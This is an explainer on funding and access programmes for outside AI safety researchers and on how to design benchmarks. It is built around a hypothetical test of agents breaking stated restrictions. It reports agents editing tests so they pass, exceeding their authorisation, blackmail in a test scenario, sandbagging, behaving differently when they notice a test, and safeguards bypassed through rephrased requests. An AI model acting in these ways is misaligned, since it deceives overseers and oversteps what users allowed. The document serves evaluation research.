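# Researcher access programmes and the making of quantitative AI safety benchmarks

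## What researcher access programmes are and why safety benchmarks need them

A researcher access programme is an ongoing scheme that gives researchers outside an AI company model access, credits, money or information for their work. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models, each run one for safety research, and foundations and governments fund similar work. Some of this support goes into safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each benchmark produces a numerical score for a model's dangerous capability, its harmful tendency, or the strength of its safeguards.

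Companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on benchmarks and similar tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review advised by more than 100 experts. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, has tied the risk thresholds in its safety framework directly to scores on public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. If such a benchmark gives too low a score, the extra safeguards may never take effect.

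### A benchmark in miniature

OffLimits is a hypothetical benchmark that measures how often an AI agent (a language model that can use software tools over many steps) breaks a clearly stated restriction to finish its job. Each of its ten tasks is a small software project with one failing test and an instruction to make the test pass without editing the test file. The agent should fix the program, but it could instead rewrite the test so that anything passes.

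A model on its own only produces text, so the researcher has to build software around it, called a harness. The harness includes the prompts, tools, memory and limits on time or tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The OffLimits harness gives the model a copy of the project, lets it read and edit files and run the tests, and stops it after 30 steps. A grader, which can be a program, a person or another model, then decides whether an answer or action counts as a success. The OffLimits grader is a short program that compares the test file before and after and counts any change as a violation. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the researcher runs each task five times, which makes 50 trials. If the file has changed in six of them, the score is 12%.

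Other choices would have produced a different score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide Anthropic published in January 2026, separates the transcript (the full record of a trial) from the outcome (the state of the environment at the end). An agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. If the OffLimits grader checked only the agent's closing message, and that message mentioned the edit in two of the six cases, the score would drop to 4% with no change in the model's behaviour. If the researcher instead raised the limit from 30 steps to 100, and some agents that had run out of steps went on to edit the file, bringing the total to nine violations, the score would be 18%. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and is incomplete if reported without the harness.

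### Capability, tendency and safeguards

The same ten projects could be used for three different measurements. To measure a capability, the researcher locks the test file, tells the model to get round the lock, and counts how often it succeeds. To measure a tendency, she leaves the ban in place and counts how often the model edits the file anyway, which is the 12% above. To measure safeguards, she takes the product as customers get it, with its refusals and filters, sends it a forbidden request in forty different wordings, and counts how many get through. The three results can differ completely. A model that can break every lock may never do so unasked, and a filter that stops all forty wordings doesn't show what the model could do without it.

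Professional evaluators make similar distinctions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes tests of capability in fields such as hacking and biology, tests for bad behaviour such as lying or taking actions nobody assigned, and assessments of a company's safety protocols. If a model does well on a capability test, its developer may make it decline certain requests from the general public.

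Tendencies are the hardest of these to measure well. In September 2025 Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* revisited a well-known test in which Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails. The emails showed that he planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's models, threatened to expose him. Much of the press coverage left out that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options one by one. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, criticised many tests of this kind for anecdotal evidence and missing control conditions. Researchers who build them reply that extreme scenarios show what a model will do under specific circumstances. That is a fair defence of a demonstration, but a benchmark of tendencies is supposed to measure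 how often a model behaves in a certain way, which a demonstration doesn't establish.

### Why outside researchers depend on the companies

Anyone who wants to run OffLimits on the strongest models has to go through the firms that own them. The models stay on company servers, and outsiders send prompts and receive answers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed the literature and interviewed twelve researchers, and found that some had dropped whole lines of work because they lacked access. One interviewee wanted to study how a model keeps track of variables such as x and y. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, did this easily, but the open models whose internals he could examine struggled, and he doubted that it was worth studying how a model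 does something it can barely do. Open models have improved a great deal since, but Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, and outsiders can't run benchmarks on those at all.

Running a benchmark also costs money. At a hypothetical price of 40 cents a trial, the 50 trials of OffLimits cost $20. A version with 200 tasks, each still run five times on each of ten models, would cost $4,000.

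Companies' usage policies, which set out what their models may be used for, also forbid some of the requests a safety researcher would like to make. Companies enforce these policies with warnings and account suspensions. OffLimits probably wouldn't be flagged, but a benchmark of requests for working malware might well be, because its traffic looks much like a criminal's. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI exempts researchers on free credits. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) warns them that the usual enforcement applies, and OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* directs anyone who thinks a suspension was a mistake to an appeal form.

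The last obstacle is that safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. This is easy to overlook because the test appears to run normally. If a model refuses 95 of 100 questions about dangerous pathogens and answers the other five correctly, its 5% score reflects its refusals and gives almost no information about its knowledge. The cleanest remedy is to test a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. If the model is closed, only the company that developed it can supply this version.

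### Four kinds of support

API credits are prepaid use of a company's models over its API. AI companies give them to researchers, typically about $1,000 at a time at OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits cover the bill but remove no other obstacles, because the researcher gets the same public models under the same rules as a paying customer. They are enough for OffLimits but not for the pathogen questions.

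Foundations, governments and AI companies give grants, which can pay for things that credits can't, such as the time of a virologist who writes the questions and checks the answers. Prizes include bug bounties, in which a company pays people who find ways round its model's safeguards. Anthropic directs researchers who specialise in such attacks to its own bounty scheme. A foundation's grant can't, however, give researchers access to a closed model that its developer withholds.

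Only the company that controls a model can give researchers deeper or earlier access to it. This may mean letting them use the model before its release, use a helpful-only version, fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), or see its internal workings. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a forum post from about 2024, listed the little that each company had done by then. OpenAI had shared GPT-4 with a few safety researchers before release and had let some academics fine-tune it, while Google DeepMind had given outsiders no deep access to its frontier models. Anthropic still limits access to non-public models to a very small number of partners who test before release, and it runs those partnerships separately from its credit programme.

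The fourth kind is work inside a company by an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access to internal systems. The companies choose whom to admit, and so far they have mostly chosen specialist organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, announced that six people from Apollo would spend four months at OpenAI. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, an outsider who tests a model before release can report how it performed, whereas someone inside can follow its development and examine the decisions behind its behaviour. Little of this work resembles running a fixed set of tasks, but it can directly affect benchmarks. Transluce, another of OpenAI's assessors, will check the company's own alignment tests for gaps, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

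### Why anyone wants outside measurement

Companies already test their own models and know them better than any outsider could, but they also gain from a good result. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and that developers often keep the results of internal evaluations to themselves. When they do, outsiders cannot check a favourable score. The evaluators who spoke to NPR made a less suspicious argument for outside testing, which is that third parties bring specialised knowledge and think of ways to probe a model that its makers have missed.

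This is why there is interest in independent benchmarks, meaning those whose design, results and publication no tested company controls. A researcher who accepts $1,000 in credits can still produce an independent benchmark, provided the company that gives the credits gets no such control in return.

However, independence does not make a benchmark accurate. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in the world. They trace it to three causes. First, many benchmarks fail to measure what their makers claim. Multiple-choice questions, for example, let a model reach the right answer by shortcuts, which inflates its score. Second, models with good scores can still behave badly in use. In one experiment, models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely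 to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Third, nobody can foresee every way in which a model will fail. Researchers got past one set of safeguards by putting harmful requests into the past tense.

Two further problems grow as models improve. One is saturation, when the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. The other is evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is being tested and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. In some experiments, models have also underperformed on tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

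The *International AI Safety Report* covers research published before December 2025, but people in the field were no more confident in evaluations in September 2026. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations were becoming less accurate as systems grew more complex. An access programme can remove price and permission as obstacles to testing, but whether the results mean anything depends on the benchmark.

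### Why companies limit access

The risk of misuse is the reason for limiting access that companies can defend most easily. A model without refusals would help a criminal as readily as a researcher, and each additional route into a system is another that attackers can exploit. The next reason is to protect trade secrets. Bucknall and Trager note that someone with full access to a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer, could approximately reconstruct the model itself. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators working on site might take proprietary information to rivals. Yet evaluators sometimes need what a company regards as crucial intellectual property in order to judge the risk.

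Staff time is another reason, and probably an underrated one. Anthropic says it sometimes receives thousands of applications for credits in a single week, and that it limits the programme to keep a free, high-volume scheme sustainable.

Misuse and theft are serious objections to sharing helpful-only models or internal data, but weak objections to giving researchers credits, which buy only what any customer can buy. Exemptions from the usage policy fall in between, because somebody has to vet each applicant. Anthropic considers such exemptions for close collaborators of its employees, which saves vetting but favours researchers who already know someone at the company.

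### From structured access to embedded evaluators

In 2022 Toby Shevlane coined the term "structured access" for letting people use an AI system through a controlled channel that prevents harmful use and copying. That summer Beth Barnes left OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, and founded the organisation that became METR, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. In October 2023 Bucknall and Trager proposed special research APIs that would offer more than the commercial ones. For some time most outsiders got credits and little else. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing in an essay covered in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Over the summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity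 benchmark, and in September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators in. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had moved into its offices with nearly the same access as an employee, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Two days later NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

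## Which programmes offer credits, grants or early access

A researcher with an idea for a safety benchmark can apply for a small amount of free model use at any time of year. Cash is harder to get because foundations and governments usually award it in rounds, and by late 2026 most of the rounds that suited benchmarks had closed. The credit schemes at OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore the natural place to start. They offer about the same amount on rather different terms.

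### OpenAI's Researcher Access Program

OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in API credits to spend on any of its public models. It lists seven areas of interest, including alignment, fairness, robustness and the potential for misuse, and also considers proposals outside them. A benchmark could fit several of these areas. Under robustness, for example, OpenAI asks how well models cope with rephrasing and typing errors.

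Applicants must have an active affiliation with a university or another research organisation and be in a country where OpenAI supports its API. Nonprofits can apply, but only for research and not for their running costs. OpenAI says it especially wants to help people with limited financial and institutional resources, but the affiliation rule excludes those who have no institution.

OpenAI accepts applications all year but reviews them only in March, June, September and December. Successful applicants wait roughly four to six weeks for their credits. A team that applies in early October might not be able to use its credits until late January or February.

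The credits expire a year after OpenAI grants them, and OpenAI doesn't extend them. Building a benchmark can take much longer than running it, so a team that applies with only a rough idea could spend eight months writing tasks and checking the grader, and have four months left for the runs. It makes more sense to apply once the harness works on a handful of tasks. The ten-task version of OffLimits, which costs $20 to run on one model, is about the right size for such a pilot, and a team could pay for it itself.

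OpenAI ties the credits to the account and institution named in the application, so a doctoral student who moves to another university has to reapply. Anyone who runs out of credits also has to reapply and include details of their progress. Rate limits, which cap how much an account can use the API in a given period, can delay a benchmark that sends thousands of requests. Researchers can ask OpenAI to raise the limits, but those on a free account first have to register a payment card. OpenAI places a temporary $5 hold on the card but still deducts the cost of the research from the credits.

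### Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program

Anthropic gives successful applicants $1,000 in API credits, and more in rare cases. The credits cover its standard models but not the Claude web app. Anthropic supports only the AI safety and alignment topics that it considers high priority, which is a narrower scope than OpenAI's. Its programme description lists no requirement for an institutional affiliation, only for details of the team and the research topic. Like OpenAI, it turns away applicants in countries where it doesn't offer its models.

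Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month, so applicants usually wait weeks rather than months. It writes only to the people it accepts, so an applicant who hears nothing shortly after the review can assume they were rejected, and won't be told why. Researchers can reapply with updated information after a significant time. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month and doesn't say how many it approves, so it is risky to plan a project that depends on being accepted. Anthropic suggests that people who can't wait for the next review buy credits in the meantime.

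Anthropic recommends that a group submit one application and share the credits through one account, so a team of five should expect one award rather than five. Anthropic also provides an email address for urgent problems, such as running out of credits just before a major conference. With OpenAI, a researcher in that position would have to rejoin the quarterly queue.

A benchmark team may also want older models and fine-tuning, which this programme leaves out. The team needs older models to show how scores have changed over time. Anthropic gives access to certain retired models in special cases, but through a separate form and at the standard price. It doesn't offer fine-tuning through its own API and points researchers to Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, which introduced fine-tuning as a preview for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The free credits don't cover fine-tuning on Bedrock.

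### Larger support from OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2024 Anthropic launched an initiative to fund evaluations by outside organisations. Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* lists among its priorities tests for the company's AI Safety Levels, the tiers that determine which safety and security measures a model needs. These tests cover hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous operation; manipulation of people; and misalignment, among other risks. Anthropic also wanted tens of thousands of difficult science questions, tools that let experts build evaluations without writing code, and trials with thousands of participants to measure how much a model helps people with a task.

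Anthropic has not published funding amounts for this initiative, saying only that they depend on each project's needs and stage. Successful applicants can consult Anthropic's specialists while they refine their evaluations. This help is valuable, but it involves the company in designing tests of its own models. It is unclear whether the initiative is still running. Anthropic's announcement still has an application form and a promise of rolling review, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, called the initiative a one-off in its 2025 comparison, *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers*. Applicants should check with Anthropic before writing a full proposal.

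OpenAI has directed more of its larger support to individual researchers. Its pilot Safety Fellowship, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, gives outside researchers a monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor at OpenAI. Fellows can work remotely or from an office in Berkeley, and OpenAI (2026) expects each to produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper, dataset or benchmark. They get API credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they can build much the same benchmarks as researchers with ordinary credits. Applications closed on 3 May 2026. An earlier OpenAI scheme, the Superalignment Fast Grants of 2023, offered $10 million for technical research on the safety of AI systems more capable than humans, according to the Future of Life Institute.

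OpenAI has also invited outside safety and security researchers to apply for access to its next models before release. *Early access for safety testing* asked them to build new evaluations or to demonstrate, under controlled conditions, how the models could cause serious harm. OpenAI wanted demonstrations that widely used models couldn't already produce. One of its examples of suitable work was AgentHarm, a benchmark of how harmful AI agents can be. The scheme supplemented OpenAI's formal safety testing. Applications closed on 10 January 2025.

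Most other early or deep access has come through private arrangements. For instance, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic had given Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research employee-level access. Such arrangements can produce good research, but they have no formal application process.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The same comparison by the Future of Life Institute found no funding or mentoring for outside safety researchers at Meta, xAI, or the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. It found only mentoring at Google DeepMind, through MATS, a research training programme. It didn't cover Microsoft. These findings date from 2025, and any of the companies may have started offering support since.

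A company can also help researchers by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that they can run it without permission. In 2025 Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI published the weights of their leading models, while Google and xAI had released only weaker models. Public weights are better than credits for some kinds of measurement, but researchers have to find suitable hardware themselves.

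Google's most useful offer for benchmark builders comes from Kaggle, its platform for data science competitions. *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* explains that anyone can build a benchmark there and run it on models from several companies for free, within a quota. Kaggle records the exact outputs so others can check the results, and it can handle tasks in which a model uses tools or runs code, both of which OffLimits needs.

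Researchers who need more than the quota can apply for a Benchmarks Resource Grant. *Benchmarks Resource Grants*, a copy of Kaggle's announcement from 71North, a partnership studio at Northern Illinois University, lists a higher quota, help from Kaggle's engineers, and publicity among Kaggle's more than 30 million users. The grant covers leading models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). Kaggle promises to run each benchmark on new models and update the leaderboard. These updates may be more useful than the free model access, since a team whose funding has ended often has no money to test next year's models. Kaggle doesn't mention cash or a deadline in the announcement.

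71North also describes Kaggle's competition grants, which suit a team that knows which ability it wants to measure but wants others to invent the tasks. Kaggle has hosted one such contest, on measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence.

Google also gives academics credits for its cloud computing service. These could pay for the machines that run a harness or an open model, though the scheme isn't specific to safety. Google limits the grants to faculty, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers at accredited institutions, and to eligible research nonprofits, in approved countries. Applications are open all year, and applicants have to estimate their costs in advance. Decisions usually take six to eight weeks, according to Google's *Application guidelines*.

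Microsoft contributes to two shared funds, the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, both described below. Meta and xAI are not named as contributors to either fund.

### Foundations, governments and shared funds

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work, had three calls open in early 2025 that could have paid for a benchmark. All three have closed. The *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research set aside about $40 million for grants, typically of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants could ask for salaries, data from human workers, or just the cost of using companies' models. One of its 21 research areas covered which rules AI agents readily break and which they tend to keep, which is almost exactly what OffLimits measures. Applications closed on 15 April 2025.

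A second call was entirely about evaluation. In its *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations, Open Philanthropy sought difficult tests of whether AI agents could contribute to a global catastrophe, for instance by automating AI research or carrying out cyberattacks. It wanted tests of capabilities rather than tendencies, so OffLimits in its standard form wouldn't have qualified. The foundation had already funded benchmarks of AI agents through a call in November 2023, and several were later used to test models before release.

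When the capability call closed on 14 April 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) directed late applicants to its general call on AI governance, which also covered model evaluations and closed on 25 January 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* on governance lists the usual range for a first grant as $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The foundation preferred smaller projects to try other funders first. It expects its total spending on AI governance to grow in 2026 and will probably open more governance calls, but hasn't decided when. Meanwhile, it is moving staff towards finding promising projects itself, which probably favours researchers they already know.

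Coefficient Giving still accepts applications for what it calls capacity-building funding, which has gone to training programmes, events, groups, and resources such as blogs and podcasts. This funding could suit somebody who wants to teach researchers how to build benchmarks, but it is a poor fit for building one.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world. It closed on 1 August 2025, according to the government's notice on Contracts Finder (2025), although it still looks open on the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page. Its terms may be useful to know if the institute runs something similar. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, and those who got through worked on the full proposal with one of the institute's researchers. The institute paid monthly in arrears, after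 the team had reported on its milestones. It gave advances only in exceptional circumstances, so a small nonprofit would have needed savings to cover the first months.

The AI Security Institute also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund that awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients could also get cloud computing, API credits and advice from the institute's alignment team. This round is closed too. The institute says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are among the contributors, so some of the money comes from companies whose models a benchmark would test.

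The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. It is now managed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body those four companies founded. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 projects that shared more than $5 million, an average of over $450,000 each. They included a benchmark for industrial control systems and tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. The fund had called for proposals in late 2024, about a year before the announcement. AI models can change a great deal in a year, so a benchmark that was difficult when proposed may be easy by the time the money arrives. The fund reserves its remaining money for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks in safety research, according to Frontier Model Forum's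 *AI Safety Fund*.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, has offered some of the largest grants. Its Science of Trustworthy AI programme, which stopped taking proposals on 17 May 2026, offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million in another, each for one to three years. A narrower call, which closed on 8 August 2026, offered up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, depending on the tier, for research on the risks that arise when large numbers of AI agents interact. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* lists Google DeepMind, Google.org and the British research agency ARIA among the call's joint funders.

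The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, instead offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks through its SafeBench competition, which closed to entries in February 2025. Such prizes don't cover initial costs, so they mainly suit teams that can pay for the work some other way.

Other schemes provide services rather than money. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme of the US National Science Foundation and Department of Energy, gives American researchers supercomputer time, software, data and models. Granted AI, a directory of grants, mentions one past award of 10,500 node hours (a node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer). Snorkel AI, a company that sells training and test data, offers academics data services and engineering time for building benchmarks. Its *Terms & conditions* exclude cash and state that the programme exists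 to produce open datasets, benchmarks and publications, so it is a bad match for a team that wants to keep most of its tasks private.

### The main programmes compared

| Programme | What it gives, and how much | Who may apply | Review and status | Models covered | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits | Researchers with an affiliation; research nonprofits | Quarterly; open | OpenAI's public models | Extensions and transfers |
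| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | $1,000 in API credits, rarely more | AI safety and alignment researchers | Monthly; open | Anthropic's standard models | Non-public models, fine-tuning, the web app |
| Anthropic's evaluation initiative | Funding and advice; no published amounts | Outside organisations | Rolling at launch; status unclear | No stated limit | No stated exclusions |
| Kaggle Benchmarks Resource Grants | Extra model use, hosting, engineering help | Researchers building new benchmarks | No published deadline | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Qwen | Cash |
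| Google Cloud research credits | Cloud computing, based on estimated costs | Academics and research nonprofits | Rolling, 6–8 weeks; open | Any the team can run itself | Unapproved countries |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Stipend, computing, credits, mentor | Outside researchers, engineers and practitioners | **Closed** 3 May 2026 | Models available through API credits | Internal systems |
| OpenAI early access | Use of models before release | Safety and security researchers | **Closed** 10 January 2025 | OpenAI's next frontier models | A part in formal safety testing |
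| Coefficient Giving, technical safety | $50,000–$5 million | Experts and newcomers | **Closed** 15 April 2025 | Any the team can buy | Little, though some topics faced a higher bar |
| Coefficient Giving, governance | $200,000–$2 million a year at first | Anyone | **Closed** 25 January 2026 | Any the team can buy | Work unrelated to catastrophic risk |
| AI Security Institute Challenge Fund | £50,000–£200,000 | Universities and nonprofits worldwide | **Closed** 1 August 2025 | Any the team can buy | Payment in advance, with rare exceptions |
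| Alignment Project | £50,000–£1 million; some computing and credits | Researchers in any discipline | **Closed**; repeat unlikely in 2026 | Any the team can buy | Work outside alignment |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $5 million across 11 projects in 2025 | Independent researchers | Two rounds made; remainder for narrow projects | Any the team can buy | Broad projects |
| Schmidt Sciences, Trustworthy AI | Up to $5 million over 1–3 years | Teams doing technical research | **Closed** 17 May 2026 | Any the team can buy | Work outside its research agenda |

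The credit schemes in this table stop at about $1,000, and the smallest typical grant is around $50,000. A project that needs $5,000 or $10,000 is too big for the credit schemes and too small for a typical grant, though that amount would be plenty for many benchmarks that a graduate student could build alone.

### Matching a project to a programme

The full version of OffLimits falls into that gap, because its 200 tasks cost $400 to run on each of ten models. If two of the models are OpenAI's, two are Anthropic's and six come from other companies, an award from each credit scheme would cover the $800 for that company's models, but neither would pay towards the remaining $2,400. The team could apply for a Kaggle grant to cover the rest, or all ten models, if the harness runs on Kaggle and Kaggle offers the models the team wants. If the six other models have public weights, the team might be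 able to run them with cloud credits or NAIRR time instead.

A team that is ready in late November 2026 could still apply in time for OpenAI's December review and Anthropic's on 7 December. Anthropic's decision should come first, so the team could use Anthropic's credits to find faults in the harness before the OpenAI credits arrive and their one-year term begins.

A team whose benchmark needs expert labour needs a cash grant. If virologists have to write 300 questions and check the answers, for example, model use may be the smallest item in the budget. With the main calls closed, the team could ask Anthropic about its evaluation initiative and watch for new rounds from the AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving. In the meantime, it could use credits to produce a pilot, which would also make a later proposal more convincing. A team that wants no money from the companies it tests has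 fewer options, because the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund both take contributions from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Fellowships suit researchers who mainly need time and supervision. OpenAI called its current fellowship a pilot and hasn't promised another. Anthropic also has a fellows programme, and the Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both supplied many of the mentors at MATS.

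None of the open programmes suits a benchmark that needs an unreleased model or one that doesn't refuse requests. A team building such a benchmark would have to negotiate directly with the developer, and should do so before writing tasks it may never be able to run.

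## Defining what a safety benchmark measures

A team needs a precise definition of what its benchmark measures to interpret the scores, even though a rough idea can be enough to win credits or a grant. It helps to start from a harm anyone can picture, then ask which property of the model contributes to it, what event in a test would reveal that property, and how to turn many such events into a number.

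### From a harm to a number

Suppose an AI agent deletes a firm's customer records after its user told it to leave them alone. Hackers and faulty disks can also destroy records, but a benchmark of models can't measure those causes. The model affects the risk through its tendency to break an explicit restriction that makes a job harder. Nobody can observe this tendency directly, so the benchmark's developers build test situations with such a restriction and record whether the agent takes the forbidden action. The benchmark score is the share of trials in which it does.

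A benchmark of explicit restrictions, such as OffLimits, misses agents that overstep in ways nobody thought to forbid. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with such a case. A user asks an agent which of her emails she could archive or delete, and the agent deletes a handful itself. She loses nothing important, but Zhang and colleagues still count a violation because she had asked only for suggestions. OffLimits wouldn't count one, because she never told the agent not to delete anything. Both definitions are reasonable, but a reader who saw only "unauthorised actions: 12%" couldn't tell which one the team had used.

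Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and describe the usual result as a proxy of a proxy. A set of prompts stands in for an abstract idea such as safety, and a score stands in for the model's answers. Researchers have rarely checked the scales of these scores against anything outside the test, so halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm its users encounter.

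### How OffLimits counts violations

Ten coding projects with a single kind of restriction are too narrow to measure a general tendency. The full version of OffLimits therefore has 300 tasks, rather than the 200 in the earlier cost estimates. They are divided into 30 scenario families of 10, and each family pairs one kind of job with one kind of restriction. The original coding projects make up one family. In others, the agent has to tidy a mailbox without deleting anything, or clean up a customer database without opening a folder of medical notes. The agent can finish every task without breaking the restriction, but breaking it would be quicker.

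Before running any model, the team lists the actions that each restriction forbids. A trial counts as one violation if the agent performs or attempts any of these actions, no matter how many. The score is the number of violations divided by the number of trials in which the harness worked properly. Running each task five times gives 1,500 trials, so 180 violations would give a score of 12% if the harness worked properly in every trial.

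Zhang and colleagues' AuthorizationBench is the closest real counterpart and uses much the same formula. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Four models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 trials. The choice of harness mattered even for a single model, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overstepping in 13.5% of trials in one harness and 18.9% in another.

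Some trials are hard to classify because permission can be ambiguous, as when an agent that may not delete emails archives them instead. The list of forbidden actions settles such cases in advance but misses violations that its writers didn't foresee, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their benchmark. Permission also becomes ambiguous when other instructions conflict with the restriction. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) deals with this by presenting each of its 40 scenarios in two versions. In one, the user demands a certain result, and in the other, the agent only has an incentive to achieve it. An agent that breaks a rule in the second version does so with less prompting. OffLimits uses no demands that a reasonable person could take as lifting the restriction.

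An agent might also ask for permission. In OffLimits, a simulated user then replies that the restriction stands, and anything forbidden that the agent does afterwards counts as a violation. Zhang and colleagues provide a similar user, and agents that consulted it before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of trials, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. This difference may arise because cautious models ask more often, but a test harness without a simulated user could well produce a higher rate of overstepping.

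Accidental changes to a protected file also count, because the log shows the forbidden change but can't show what the agent intended. For example, the agent might run a tool that reformats every file in the project, including the protected one.

Refusals and failures cause more trouble, because an agent that never reaches the restriction can't break it. The invented results below show how much this can matter.

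| Outcome | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the restriction | 180 | 150 |
| Had the opportunity but kept to the restriction | 820 | 450 |
| Got stuck before the restriction mattered | 350 | 900 |
| Refused to start | 150 | 0 |
| **Violations in all 1,500 trials** | **12%** | **10%** |
| **Violations in trials with an opportunity** | **18%** | **25%** |

The weaker model scores better only because it got stuck so often. The same thing happens in real tests. In AuthorizationBench, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort stayed within its instructions but failed to finish the task in up to 34.3% of trials, depending on the harness.

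OffLimits uses the share of all trials as its score. If it used only the trials with an opportunity, each model's rate would come from a different set of tasks, namely those it was skilled and willing enough to get into, and the weaker model's set might consist mostly of easy ones. OffLimits also publishes the other rows and the share of jobs that the model finished, because an agent that refused every job would score a perfect 0%. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 and found that 24 measured only safety, with no check on whether the agent was still useful.

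### What a score of 12% means

A score of 12% means this model, in this harness, took or attempted a forbidden action in 12% of trials on these 300 tasks. A different sample of tasks would give a somewhat different score, and a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere.

It doesn't mean that the model breaks restrictions in 12% of real jobs, because the team deliberately chose jobs in which the restriction gets in the way. To get from one figure to the other, somebody has to estimate how common such jobs are. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction for benchmarks of harmful requests:

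calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had similar refusal rates for requests about self-harm (97.8%) and requests for hateful or toxic content (95.1%), but the hateful or toxic requests were nearly three times as common in a large collection of real chats. Adjusted for how common each kind of request is, the model would comply with about 1 self-harm request and 7 hateful or toxic ones in every 100,000 queries. Similarly, if one real job in 200 resembled an OffLimits task, a 12% violation rate on that benchmark would imply about 600 violations per million jobs. That figure assumes that the model behaves the same at work as in the test, which the benchmark alone can't establish.

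### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing. Psychologists could not check a personality score against a direct measurement of personality, so they had to rely on indirect evidence, as people who build benchmarks do.

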